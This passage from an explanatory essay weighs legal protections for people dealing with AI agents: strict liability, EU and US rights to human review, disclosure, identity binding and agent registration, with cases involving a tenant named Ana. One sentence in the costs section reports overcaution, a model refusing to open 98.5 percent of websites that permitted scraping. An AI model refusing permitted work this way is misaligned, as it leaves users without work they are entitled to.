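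One answer is *strict liability*, under which the user pays for harm the agent causes even if he was careful. The user chose the agent and benefits from it, and the counterparty did neither. But strict liability would make Robb pay for harm caused by a confusing permission that Meta designed, and Blycha and colleagues warn that people may avoid agents altogether if they can't insure against the liability. A fairer version would let the counterparty claim from the user, who is easier to identify, and let the user recover the money from the provider when the product was at fault.

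Such claims would often be for losses too small to pursue, like the keyboard buyer's petrol and lost evening. A fixed sum per violation, like the $500 that Americans can claim for an illegal automated call, would give people a reason to complain, though it could also encourage lawsuits over trivial mistakes. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't compensate Ana for an expensive lease.

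A right to reach a human would help protect people before they are harmed. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts significant decisions made by software alone. When it allows such a decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can ask for human intervention. Since June 2026, EU rules have also let people buying financial services remotely ask for a human when a company uses a chatbot or similar tool to explain the contract. New laws in California and Colorado will add rights for some customers and applicants in January.

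Ana's case doesn't fit any of these neatly. She could argue under Article 22 that the agent alone had refused to drop the increase, but the landlord could answer that she had negotiated a lease and signed it. A broader right would require a large company to provide staff and would take up part of a self-employed plumber's working day. It would also achieve little if the human read only the AI's summary before repeating its answer. Colorado addresses part of this problem by requiring a reviewer who can change the decision.

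### Would any of this have helped Ana?

If all these protections had been in place when Ana wrote her first email, she could have marked it as personal, and her landlord would have seen the full text. He might then have read about the school, though he might still have refused. If she hadn't known about the mark, he would still have seen only the summary. In either case, the provider couldn't have trained a model on her email.

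The protections would change the drafted reply least, because the landlord already approves it before sending. A small change to the product might do more than a new law. The drafting assistant could write the refusal and leave a gap for the landlord to add something personal. Even if he added a cliché, he would have chosen it himself.

Ana would notice the biggest difference with the agent, whose first message would identify it as an AI and offer to pass her to the landlord. She could choose not to mention the school, or wait for him to answer. Marek could refuse to deal with the agent without explaining his debts to it. None of this guarantees either of them a lower rent. The landlord, already tired of the matter, might insist on 8 percent in person when the agent would have settled for 6.

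### What the protections would cost

Refusing all AI agents would shut out people who depend on them. A blind person might ask an assistant to open a web page and read it aloud, and a site that blocks automated visitors would block that assistant. Models can also be too cautious. When Imperial and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to ignore websites' rules, it refused to open 98.5 percent of the sites that had no rule against scraping.

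An exemption for people who use AI as their voice would help, but they shouldn't have to disclose a disability to every garage they call. It would be better to exempt that use of AI, whoever is calling, though it's harder to decide what qualifies when the caller also relies on the AI to plan the call and answer questions.

Identification reduces the user's privacy. A tenant can ring the council anonymously to ask whether her landlord may cut off the heating. If her agent must give her name, she may not dare to ask. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. An ID could instead prove only that a real person is responsible. A trusted intermediary would keep the name and reveal it when the law requires, but its records would be valuable to thieves.

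*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggests that attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, such as a company's dealings with critical infrastructure. The European Commission goes much further and expects agents to disclose whom they act for. A sensible middle course would be to require the user's name before an agent makes a contract or arranges a meeting, but not when it only asks for a price.

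Registration could also strengthen the largest companies. Nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Big providers can afford audits and certificates more easily than a student who builds an agent from free software. Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents, which would make registration a condition of doing business. The companies that check the credentials may also sell competing agents. Amazon already keeps Muse out of its shop, and Google would decide how Gmail labels other companies' agents.

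An open standard with free registration would make it easier for small developers to compete, but it would also let a spammer register a thousand agents unless each registration could be traced to a real person. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding partly to prevent this kind of abuse, but it requires someone to keep the names of people who might have good reasons to stay anonymous.
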